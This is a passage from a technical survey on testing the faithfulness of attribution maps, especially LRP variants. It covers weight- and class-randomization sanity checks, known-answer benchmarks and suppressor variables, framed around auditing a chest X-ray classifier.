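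Under their approach, an auditor of the chest X-ray classifier would choose a test that matches the claim being made. To test the claim "The marker raised this score," the auditor would replace the marker with a realistic background and measure the change in the score. An average over thousands of deleted pixels is a poor substitute. To test "The lungs are enough for this diagnosis," the auditor would keep the lungs and replace everything else. The classifier could pass this second test and still use the marker, because the lungs and the marker may each produce the same score without the other.

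## Testing whether the map depends on the model and the chosen class

Unlike perturbation tests, which change only the input, two other kinds of test leave the radiograph unchanged. A randomization test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. A class sensitivity test keeps the trained weights and compares the maps for two outputs, such as COVID-19 and pneumonia. If the map stays the same in either test, the auditor has reason to doubt that it explains this network's score for this diagnosis.

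### Replacing the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a weight test and a label test. The weight test randomizes the network's weights one block at a time, starting from the output layer, until no trained weights remain. A variant randomizes a single layer and keeps the others. For the label test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a second network to more than 95% accuracy on them. This network has memorized its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. If a map stays the same when the network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

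Deciding whether a map has changed takes a measure of similarity. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps A and B patch by patch:

SSIM = (2·μ_A·μ_B + C1) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C1) · (2·σ_AB + C2) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C2)

Here μ is the mean of a patch, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C1 and C2 are constants that keep the denominators from getting close to zero. Identical maps score 1. If both patches have the same mean and a variance of 1, the score is almost equal to their covariance, so unrelated maps score close to 0.

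In Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, did not change. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug had exaggerated this result, but Guided Backpropagation still failed when they repeated the test.

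Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 in a ReLU network, but not LRP itself. After they randomized several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution still resembled the original. When they kept the signs of the attributions, however, the rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

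The outline remains because the method multiplies by the input, so a zero pixel gets zero attribution under any weights and a bright pixel usually gets a large one. An LRP-0 map of a radiograph with a black background would therefore still trace the patient's body after the weights were randomized, and an auditor judging it by eye could mistake it for a map of the trained network.

The argument against a method that fails the weight test is as follows.

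1. A faithful map depends on the weights, because the weights determine what the network computes.
2. This method's map hardly changes when random weights replace the trained ones.
3. So the map is not faithful.

The argument can only count against a method. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass the test, because it would produce a new map for every network. The argument also has two gaps, which are the subject of most of the later dispute. Premise 1 has to mean that the map changes a lot, which follows only if the randomized network treats the input very differently. Premise 2 depends on how one measures the change.

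### How the explained class disappears

Sixt and colleagues ran the weight test on several LRP rules and related methods, and found that many of them failed. They also gave a mathematical reason, which is clearest for the z-plus-rule. Because that rule counts only positive contributions, each layer divides relevance into shares that are never negative. The shares form a matrix, and passing relevance down through the network multiplies these matrices together. Suppose that every layer has two neurons and that the matrix is always

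0.7  0.4

0.3  0.6

The left column shows that the first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second. The right column shows the shares for the second neuron. Suppose an explanation of COVID-19 starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and an explanation of pneumonia starts with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Relevance for COVID-19 | Relevance for pneumonia | Difference |
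|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.5725, 0.4275 | 0.5700, 0.4300 | 0.0024 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the two maps by 0.3, so after five layers only 0.24% of it is left and both maps are close to 4/7 and 3/7. The product of the matrices is then close to rank one, which means that its columns are nearly multiples of each other and every starting vector produces nearly the same pattern, up to scale. The choice of class therefore has almost no effect on where the relevance goes, though it can still change the total, because relevance starts from the logit, and a negative logit reverses every sign.

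Sixt and colleagues prove their theorem for any sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit with no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal when their neurons pass relevance to entirely different neurons below, so their relevance never mixes. When the limit meets both conditions, each multiplication replaces the columns with positive mixtures of earlier ones, which narrows the range of directions they cover.

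The mixing is not wrong in itself. If a network had only positive weights, its outputs would blend in the same way and nearly identical maps would be correct. But a classifier also uses negative weights to keep its classes apart, and the z-plus-rule leaves those out. Let

h1 = 0.7·x1 + 0.3·x2

h2 = 0.4·x1 + 0.6·x2

A = 3·h1 − 2·h2

B = 3·h2 − 2·h1

where A and B are the logits of two classes. At (1, 1) both hidden neurons and both logits equal 1. Multiplying out gives A = 1.3·x1 − 0.3·x2 and B = −0.2·x1 + 1.2·x2, so x1 supports A and counts against B.

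| | A: x1, x2 | B: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1.3, −0.3 | −0.2, 1.2 |
| Z-plus-rule | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 |

The z-plus-rule gives x1 40% of the relevance for class B, even though x1 counts against B. With more layers like the first, the z-plus maps for the two classes would become almost the same, however strongly the last layer separated the classes.

LRP-0 avoids this because its shares can be negative. In the last layer, it passes down shares of 3 and −2 from A, and −2 and 3 from B, which multiplies the difference between the two explanations by 5. The layer below multiplies that difference by 0.3, leaving 1.5, the true difference between the effects of x1 on A and on B.

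### What happened in trained image classifiers

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction with 200 images on two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They computed one map for the correct class and another for a class chosen at random. The SSIM of the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge to a single pattern, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example from VGG-16, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were nearly identical.

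The weight test divided the methods into the same two groups. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a whole map, as expected when a logit changes sign, so the researchers also compared each map with its inverse and kept the higher score.

In their third experiment, Sixt and colleagues kept the weights and activations unchanged but replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two different random vectors. They passed both down and measured the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. For every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, the similarity rose to at least 0.99. The alpha-beta-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 converged too, although it uses negative contributions. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. Sixt and colleagues describe the maps from large values of α and β as rather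 noisy.

Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are still 0.14 apart, so methods near this value may keep some information about the class. The z-plus-rule was among the fastest to converge, and its median similarity was above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network.

DeepLIFT is a good test of this explanation. One of its rules lets positive and negative relevance influence each other in the linear layers. When Sixt and colleagues separated the two, DeepLIFT also converged, as the theory predicts. So the map loses information about the class because of how a rule treats signs, not because relevance is passed backward. The gamma-rule lies between LRP-0 and the z-plus-rule, and how much class information it preserves presumably depends on γ.

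The problem could go unnoticed because most ImageNet photographs show a single object. A map that highlights the object looks reasonable for any class, and readers can blame the network if a map looks wrong. Similarly, a z-plus map of a chest radiograph with relevance over the lungs would look equally sensible as an explanation of normal, pneumonia or COVID-19.

### Why composites help only partly

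The usual remedy is a composite that uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues tested two such composites, with α = 1 and α = 2 in the convolutional layers. When they randomized the weights of VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, the maps changed, but mostly in scale. Some regions of the image became stronger and others weaker, while the details within each region kept their pattern.

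This is because LRP-0 preserves information about the chosen class only down to the first convolutional layer it reaches. From there on, the shares are again all or mostly positive, and convergence begins. Convergence is slower than in fully connected layers because a convolutional neuron combines inputs from only a small patch. Relevance from the left lung and the corner marker can therefore stay separate for a while, so a composite map of VGG-16 may correctly show that the marker matters more for one diagnosis than for another. The map is much less informative about which details within the lung favour COVID-19 over pneumonia.

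On ResNet-50, the composites did not prevent the maps from converging across the whole image. This network has less spatial information to preserve. Its last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3 by 3 filters connect almost every position with every other. The network then averages over the whole grid, so the backward pass sends the same gradient to all 49 positions.

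Other researchers have tried to recover the class by subtracting one map from another. In the two-neuron example, subtracting the pneumonia map from the COVID-19 map after five layers leaves 0.0024 and −0.0024. Software that rescales the colours would show one pixel as vivid red and the other as vivid blue. But with this matrix, the difference between any two classes has the same pattern, and the choice of classes determines only its size and sign. According to Sixt and colleagues, contrastive LRP, which works by subtraction, doesn't solve the underlying problem. A related method uses negative shares in the last layer only. This makes the map more sensitive to the class, but Sixt and colleagues expect that sensitivity to disappear again in a network with more fully connected layers.

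### Why a good map may change only a little

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied to both papers in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Four of them (Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek) had helped invent LRP, so they were defending their own method, but their arguments can be checked independently. They accept that a map should depend on the weights, but reject the assumption that the map that changes most is the best.

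They begin with a conflict between two tests. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), they replaced the 30 regions with the highest attributions, one after another, with blurred copies. The output fell much faster when several LRP variants or Guided Backpropagation chose the regions than when the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients did. The weight test ranked the methods in roughly the reverse order. Both tests are supposed to measure how well a map reflects the model, so at least one must also be measuring something else.

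Gradient methods may do well in this test partly because the gradient of a deep ReLU network resembles noise, which counts against them as attribution methods. The SSIM formula has the covariance of the two maps in its numerator, and two unrelated maps have a covariance of zero. Binder and colleagues prove that among pairs of maps with given means and no negative covariance, the expected SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. A method that ignored the network and drew random numbers would therefore get the lowest expected SSIM, which is the best possible score.

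A second argument is that the lower layers have already discarded some of the input. Suppose the researcher randomizes only the upper part of a network. If the lower part doesn't respond to a pixel, no upper part can respond to it, whatever its weights. A faithful map has to give that pixel no relevance both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps more alike. Binder and colleagues show this in VGG-16 with everything above layer 12 randomized, using a composite of the gamma-rule and LRP-0. In their photographs, the outlines of a fish and a golf ball kept their relevance under five different sets of random weights, while the surface of a lake and the grass stayed blank. A map of the activations at layer 12, which doesn't involve any class, had much the same structure.

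Large activations also tend to dominate the computation in later layers. Suppose a neuron has random weights centred on zero and two groups of inputs of equal size, one with activations at least five times those of the other. If the stronger group's contribution is positive, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 6%. The regions that activate the lower layers most will therefore usually dominate the randomized network's map too. The theorem covers only a single neuron, and the evidence that the effect carries through a whole network is empirical.

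Skip connections can prevent randomization from changing the output much. In networks such as ResNets, they copy activations past a layer and add them to the layer's output, so randomizing the layer leaves the copied activations intact. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the end of ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP map barely changed. They separated the relevance that had passed through the skip connection from that which had passed through the randomized layer, and only the second part was different. A similar map was the correct result here, because the network was still computing something similar.

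These arguments refute premise 1 in the strong form that the weight test depends on. They do not establish how much a faithful map should change, and the photographs show only that some similarity is legitimate. The blurring test can't determine the right amount either, since Binder and colleagues call it imperfect. They conclude that the weight test can still show whether randomization affects a map, but that one should not use the size of the effect to rank two methods that both pass.

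### Where to draw the line

A pass/fail test needs a threshold for deciding whether a map has changed. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) proposes one based on how SSIM relates to perceived similarity, and counts a method as sensitive for an image only if randomizing each layer on its own changes the map. Given the ResNet-34 result, this is too strict, because a faithful map may have to stay the same when a skip connection bypasses the randomized layer. A fairer version would first check that the logits have changed.

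The threshold also means little unless the measure is stated. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares maps from a vision transformer before and after full randomization, using 28 examples. LRP is not among its methods, but its results show how much the measures can differ. The last column below gives the overlap between the top tenths of the two maps, which would be about 0.10 for unrelated maps. The RISE method averages the output over many random masks.

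| | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's built-in attribution | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

RISE clearly fails and Integrated Gradients does best when the maps are compared by cosine similarity. Comparing them by overlap reverses the order, although *qZACH-ViT* describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive on all its measures. Smooth maps with mostly positive values have a high cosine similarity even when their peaks are in different places. Overlap is more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the marker is among the most relevant regions.

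The test's result also depends on the images and the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a map that highlights the digit may be right for both a trained network and a random one. They designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted that photograph for a trained network, but their maps for a random network covered both photographs. Guided Backpropagation thus passed this test, although it had failed the original one.

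Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the failure came from the task more than the method, and that the corrected test may be so easy that it can't distinguish between methods. The first conclusion goes a little too far, since a method that depends on the weights in one task can still ignore important weights in another. But their point about single objects is reasonable, and it also applies to the label test. A network that has memorised random labels for digits still has to recognise each image by its strokes, so a faithful map of it would highlight strokes too.

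The result of the weight test can depend as much on the network as on the task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to three networks that locate objects in photographs. Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0, which has no ReLUs, so the method had nothing to discard and worked like the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the randomized maps had a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM even as the pattern moved across the image. The study used only 15 images and scored many of the maps by eye, but it supports running the test on the classifier under audit instead of relying on a published result.

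### Revised randomization tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test. They randomized the layers starting from the input, or randomized all of them, so that no trained lower layers could pass on their structure. They also proposed two new scores.

The smooth model parameter randomisation test (Smooth MPRT) reduces noise in the maps before comparing them. For both the trained and the randomized network, it averages the maps for 50 copies of the image, each with small random changes. If a method had passed mainly because of noise, its SSIM should now rise. It did rise for the gradient and SmoothGrad, but hardly changed for the z-plus-rule. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise that averaging removes therefore explains some of the advantage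 of gradient methods, but most of the gap remains. Some noise may survive the averaging, and the argument about inherited irrelevance still applies until the randomization reaches every layer.

Efficient MPRT does not compare two maps directly. It sorts the values of each map into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy after full randomization:

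score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The idea is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so its map should look more random. Pure noise no longer gets a good score, because randomizing the network does not change its entropy. The new weakness is that a histogram does not record where the values are. If randomization moved all the relevance from the lungs to the marker without changing its distribution, the score would be zero even though the map had changed completely.

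With this score, no method was consistently best across four combinations of network and data, and none reached the entropy of a random map. Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods they tested perform poorly in absolute terms. That conclusion holds only if the entropy of a random map is the right target, but a faithful map need not reach it, since even a random network responds to the image it receives. The finding that no method was consistently best is more solid, and it fits the advice not to use randomization to rank methods.

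### Does the reply cover class insensitivity?

Most of the reply by Binder and colleagues does not apply when only the explained class changes. The weights are not randomized, so skip connections cannot preserve an old output. The two classes' logits come from the same trained network, and if they respond differently to the image, faithful maps must show that difference.

Two of their points still apply. Pixels that the lower layers ignore should be blank for every class, so maps for two classes will always have something in common. Noise can also lower the SSIM between classes, as it does between networks, so gradient noise may explain some of the gap between the scores near 1 and those of 0.4 to 0.8. But neither point explains why a z-plus map hardly depends on the class, because ignored pixels explain only the shared blank areas and not why the remaining pixels receive the same shares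 of relevance. The experiment with random relevance vectors also avoids both problems, because it compares two backward passes through identical weights and activations.

The success of LRP variants in the blurring test also doesn't show that the map depends on the chosen class. The test blurs the regions that the map ranks highest for a class and measures how far that class's score falls. In a photograph with one object, blurring the object lowers the score for almost any class the network might have chosen, so a map can do well just by locating the object. A better test would repeat the blurring with regions ranked by the map for a different class. If the original class's score fell just as fast, the map's success would not depend on the class it was computed for. Some of the LRP variants that Binder and colleagues tested also adjust the weight of negative contributions at each neuron,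 so the results of those variants are not evidence for the z-plus-rule.

Sixt and colleagues' finding therefore holds for the z-plus-rule in deep networks, and to a lesser degree for composites that use it in many layers. It does not apply to LRP-0, which has the gradient's noise instead. How much this matters depends on the audit. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem may do little harm in maps of Alzheimer's disease, where local features of the brain scan are enough for the diagnosis and there is little conflicting evidence, but they did not test this. A classifier that has to tell COVID-19 from pneumonia is a harder case, because both diagnoses may depend on the same areas of the lung.

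For that classifier, the comparison takes one extra backward pass. The auditor computes the maps for COVID-19 and pneumonia with the same rules, then scales both before comparing them, because the choice of class can change the total relevance and its sign. If the maps are nearly the same, relevance on the marker may still mean that the lower layers respond to it, so the marker is worth testing. But such maps can't show whether the marker pushes the classifier towards COVID-19 or pneumonia. The auditor can find this out by replacing the marker with background and recording both logits.

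Many medical classifiers have only one output, disease or no disease, so there is no second class to compare. The rank-one argument still applies, because a z-plus map that loses information about the class also loses most of the information about how the upper layers use the features below. An auditor can still use a limited form of the weight test by randomizing the upper layers, confirming that the score no longer follows the original across a set of radiographs, and checking whether the maps have changed. If the maps have not changed, they reflect the lower layers and provide little evidence of how the network reached its score.

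## Tests where the right answer is known

In a known-answer test, the tester builds the data or the network and so knows in advance which features matter. The tester can then compare the attribution map with a correct one, which perturbation and randomization tests don't provide. The test leaves the images and weights unchanged, which avoids the dispute over unfamiliar inputs.

A tester can build the data by putting an object in each image and making the label depend on it. The tester then knows what determines the label, but the network may have learned something else. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with objects at the centre and the edge. When they cut the images apart, the network stayed 100% accurate on the edge objects but fell to 50%, or chance, on the central ones. Their data set had only one image per class, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often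 it does. A tester who plants a feature therefore has to show separately that the network uses it. Expert outlines of lesions in medical images need the same check.

A tester who builds a network by setting its weights by hand knows what it computes and doesn't have to infer what it learned from training. But the network may behave differently from a trained one.

### Questions about artificial scenes

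Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) took the first approach in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Their 10,000 computer-drawn images each show 3 to 10 geometric objects on a plain grey surface. A network receives an image and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and picks one of 28 answers. Each of the 39,761 simple questions is about a single object, and the drawing software provides that object's exact outline. Each image comes with about four such questions, so a method can't do well by always highlighting the most prominent object.

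Mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that lies inside the outline. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the K pixels with the highest relevance that lie inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels the object covers. The scores below are averages over the 98.2% of simple questions that the network answered correctly.

| | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, best setting | 0.85 | 0.72 |
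| Z-plus-rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

LRP worked best with the z-plus-rule in the hidden layers and the bounded-pixel rule at the input. It also led on complex questions, which involve comparisons and spatial relations, with a mass accuracy of 0.82 on the objects the question singles out. This is good evidence that LRP can locate the relevant object in this kind of network.

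The exact scores deserve less weight. Arras and colleagues tuned every method on the same questions they used to score it. They also tried ten ways of combining a pixel's three colour values, and for mass accuracy the best ones generally squared the values first. Squaring gives the highest values a larger share of the total. If one pixel on the object has a relevance of 3 and three pixels elsewhere have 1 each, half of the relevance is on the object, but three quarters of the squared relevance is. Squaring also removes the signs, so the scores don't show that LRP distinguishes support for an answer from evidence against it.

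The results depended heavily on the choice of rule. The epsilon-rule did "very poorly" when used in every layer, although it beat Integrated Gradients in the pixel-flipping benchmark described earlier. With the small ε used here (0.001), the rule is close to gradient times input, which also did badly. Arras and colleagues expect that gradient times input would have done better if they had subtracted the average from the images, because the grey background would then have been near zero. The epsilon-rule would probably have improved too. Integrated Gradients was just as sensitive to its reference image, and scored only 0.27 on both measures when that image was black instead of the average colour.

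Arras and colleagues use questions about colour to check whether the network really used the object in question. An object's colour is visible only on the object, so a network that gets these questions right must have used it. LRP's mass accuracy on them was 0.87, close to the 0.85 for all simple questions, and they conclude that the network focuses on the target whatever the question. The argument about colour is sound, but extending it to other questions is partly circular, because it relies on the attributions to establish what the network uses. An object's shadow may reveal its shape, for instance, and the outlines leave shadows out. The network also has to identify which object is the tiny sphere, and other objects may contribute to that. Some of the relevance outside the outline could therefore be correct.

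A map can also locate the right object without depending on the answer it is supposed to explain. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with wrong answers and found that the maps still picked out the right object. This can happen because the question changes the activations in the network's upper layers, and LRP uses these activations whichever answer it explains. Arras and colleagues report that the loss of class information did not harm their maps, but their scores would not reveal such harm.

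### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues built their networks from small detectors. For a whole number x, ReLU(x − 4) − ReLU(x − 5) is 1 if x is above 4 and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the corresponding expression for "above 5" gives a detector that is 1 only at x = 5. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, identify an exact colour, and later layers count the pixels that have it.

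In a simpler version, the image contains only white and black pixels, and the network outputs the remainder when the number of white pixels is divided by 30. In the answer key, every white pixel has the same relevance and every black pixel has none. LRP ranked first, with nearly perfect scores. But the answer key is identical to the image, so a program that simply returned the image would also score perfectly. Most LRP rules give a pixel with value zero no relevance, whatever the network does. DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients, which did about as well, used zero as their reference, so they also give these pixels none. The result shows that LRP handles this network correctly, but the task is too easy to show much more.

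Even when every weight is known, the answer key depends on how relevance is defined. This key is based on the effects of single pixels, so each white pixel is marked relevant because removing one usually lowers the output by 1. Removing 30 at once doesn't change the output, and a different definition of relevance could produce a different key for the same network.

In the colour-counting network, the logit for red is the number of red pixels. Blue pixels don't affect that logit, but they lower the probability of red by raising the logit for blue. The answer key therefore marks them as negative, whereas LRP highlighted only pixels of the winning colour. If LRP started from the red logit, its map explained that logit correctly but left out the blue pixels' effect on the probability. With 50 red and 30 blue pixels, explaining the red logit minus the blue logit would give the red pixels a total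 of 50 and the blue pixels a total of −30. Zhang and colleagues don't state which LRP rule they used, so their results don't support any particular rule.

Their tests of other methods show how much the choice of reference matters. Integrated Gradients passed their threshold with the true background colour (20, 20, 20) as the reference but failed with black, which looks almost the same. LRP-0 has a built-in reference of zero, so a background only slightly brighter than black could cause similar errors.

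Researchers can also use a known answer to check other tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by the known answer and again by the insertion test. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.02 when the network reacted unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, and 0.42 when it didn't. For the deletion test, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.61. Unfamiliar inputs therefore explain only part of the disagreement. With only eight methods, these correlations are imprecise, but they are a reason not to substitute a high insertion score for a known answer.

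### A system with known equations

The Lorenz-63 network of Higgs and colleagues offers a different kind of answer key. It is a trained network, but it forecasts a system whose equations are fully known:

dx/dt = 10·(y − x)

dy/dt = x·(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = x·y − (8/3)·z

The researchers used these equations to calculate how a small change in each variable would change the state 0.25 time units later. These derivatives are the reference for the network's gradient. Multiplying them by the starting values gives the reference for gradient times input and LRP. A third version, averaged along a path from a chosen starting point, is the reference for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

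Except under LRP's alpha-beta-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for their own kind of method, and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the reference for another kind. The researchers applied the alpha-beta-rule in just one layer, yet it agreed much less well with the equations than the epsilon- and gamma-rules did.

This doesn't make them more faithful in general. The reference for LRP is gradient times input, computed for the true system, so the test favors rules that approximate gradient times input. The equations also don't determine how to divide the output among the variables. For example, at x = 2, y = 3 and z = 3, the rate dz/dt is 6 − 8 = −2. Multiplying its derivative with respect to each variable by that variable gives 6 for x, 6 for y and −8 for z. These add up to 4 instead of −2 because the product of x and y is counted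 twice, as products are in attention layers. Higgs and colleagues therefore treat each reference as a ground truth only for the methods it matches.

Disagreement with the equations may also come from the network rather than the attribution method. A network's gradient is its exact derivative, so any gap between it and the true derivative comes from what the network learned. Overall, the forecasts were almost perfect (R² = 0.9999). Yet in calm regions, where small changes grow slowly, the forecast errors tended to be slightly smaller while the attributions agreed less with the references. Higgs and colleagues explain that a network can forecast well there with the wrong derivatives. A faithful attribution map of such a network should therefore disagree with the equations.

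### A feature that only cancels noise

The answer key is hardest to choose when the data contain suppressors, which the first section introduced. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) illustrate them in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* with a physiological measurement whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. As in the earlier example, x1 = s + d and x2 = d, where s is the disease signal and d is the deviation caused by sex. The model is x1 − x2. If s and d are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the best linear prediction of s from x1 alone is x1/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Adding x2 reduces the error to zero.

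At s = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and LRP-0 gives them relevances of 4 and −3. At d = −3, the inputs are −2 and −3, and the relevances become −2 and 3. The signal and the output are 1 in both cases. Both maps describe the model correctly, but it would be wrong to read them as showing that x2 indicates the disease or health.

| | x1, x2 at d = 3 | x1, x2 at d = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4, −3 | −2, 3 |
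| Alpha-beta-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| Z-plus-rule | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| PatternAttribution | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The z-plus-rule seems to ignore the suppressor in the first case, but only because the suppressor's contribution happens to be negative. In the second case, the rule assigns all the relevance to the suppressor.

PatternAttribution assigns no relevance to x2 in either case because it uses the training data. It builds on a 2014 proposal by Haufe and others to interpret a linear model by its pattern, the covariance of each feature with the output, instead of its weights. In this example the weights are 1 and −1, but the covariances are 1 and 0. Kindermans and others extended the idea to neural networks in 2018 by estimating a pattern for every neuron. PatternAttribution uses these patterns to choose each neuron's root point, an input at which its output is zero. LRP-0 uses (0,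 0) here, but the pattern gives (d, d), which is the input with the signal removed and the noise left in place.

Wilming and colleagues tested such methods on 100 artificial data sets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class determined a pattern on the left side of the image. A random disturbance, unrelated to the class, affected the upper left and upper right corners. A linear classifier can therefore use the upper right corner to subtract the disturbance from the upper left. The researchers counted a pixel as important only if it was statistically related to the class, so any attribution to the upper right corner was an error.

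The score was the area under the curve for separating important from unimportant pixels, where 0.5 is chance. With the strongest signal, the pattern methods scored close to 1. LIME, which fits a simple model around each input, and two methods that shuffle one pixel at a time levelled off at about 0.6. The two LRP rules, LRP-0 and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, scored moderately. In an example data set, LRP's average maps gave the upper right corner about as much weight as the upper left.

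### Should a map show suppressors?

Wilming and colleagues argue that a feature should be called important only if it is statistically related to the target, because people usually take a highlighted feature to be related to the disease. This rules out suppressors, which improve a model's predictions without being statistically related to the target themselves. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* adds that suppressors undermine the use of faithfulness metrics to measure whether an explanation is correct.

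No method that uses only the model and the input can meet this condition in general. Suppose that in another data set x1 and x2 are independent measurements and the target is their difference. The best model is again x1 − x2, and LRP-0 still gives 4 and −3 at (4, 3), but now x2 is related to the target. The two situations differ only in the data, which LRP never uses. LRP's moderate scores are therefore a reason to read its maps with care, but they are not evidence that the maps misrepresent the classifier.

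An auditor has good reason to want suppressors in the map. If someone enters the wrong sex in the patient's record, so that x2 is 0 instead of 3, the output rises from 1 to 4. If a new hospital uses a different scale and records x2 as 2·d, the output falls to 4 − 6 = −2. PatternAttribution would hide the dependence on x2 that causes both errors. Wilming and colleagues also noticed that its maps of single images barely resembled the features of those images and seemed to reflect the training data as a whole, which makes them less suitable for examining a particular output.

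For an audit of the model, the second position is more convincing, as long as the auditor reports only that the model uses x2 and makes no claim about the disease. If the marker on a radiograph has high relevance, the auditor can check in the data whether patients with that type of marker have the disease more often. If they do, the marker could be a shortcut. If they don't, it may be a suppressor. This check is not proof, because a feature unrelated to the disease on its own can still be informative in combination with others.

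### From a test network to a trained classifier

Zhang and colleagues caution that the claim that a method is faithful for a whole class of networks requires a good score on every network in the class. One pass therefore cannot prove the claim, though one failure can refute it. Even a failure can be disputed if the hand-built network is too unlike a trained one.

A pass in CLEVR-XAI is more relevant to a trained classifier, because the network in that test was itself trained. It still covers only one rule, one network and one kind of image. The objects have sharp edges and the background is empty, whereas signs of disease on a radiograph can be faint and spread over both lungs. The scores also come only from questions that the network answered correctly, so they provide no evidence about maps of wrong answers, which are often the maps an auditor needs most. Even among correct answers, the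 scores were higher when the network was very confident (0.90 instead of 0.85 for mass accuracy).

LRP's mass accuracy also varied between images, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so some maps were much worse than the average. An auditor who finds a tenth of the relevance on a marker can't tell from these results whether the classifier used the marker or the map is slightly wrong.

A closer test is to plant a marker in the training radiographs and train a copy of the classifier on them. If the copy demonstrably uses the marker but the LRP map doesn't highlight it, the auditor should not rely on that LRP rule to find markers in the original classifier. If the map does highlight it, the rule has worked on the right kind of image and network, but the original classifier has different weights and may use its markers less obviously.

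## Validation in medical imaging

Researchers who apply LRP to medical images usually compare the map with the known anatomy of the disease, an expert's outline of a lesion, the model's behaviour when something changes, or the judgement of clinicians. Of these, only the comparison with the model's behaviour tests faithfulness directly. Researchers rarely plant a marker or set a network's weights by hand. The LRP studies of brain scans and chest X-rays discussed here, from 2019 to 2022, relied mainly on anatomy. Work from 2026 focuses more on maps of wrong answers and experiments on the model.

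### Agreement with known anatomy

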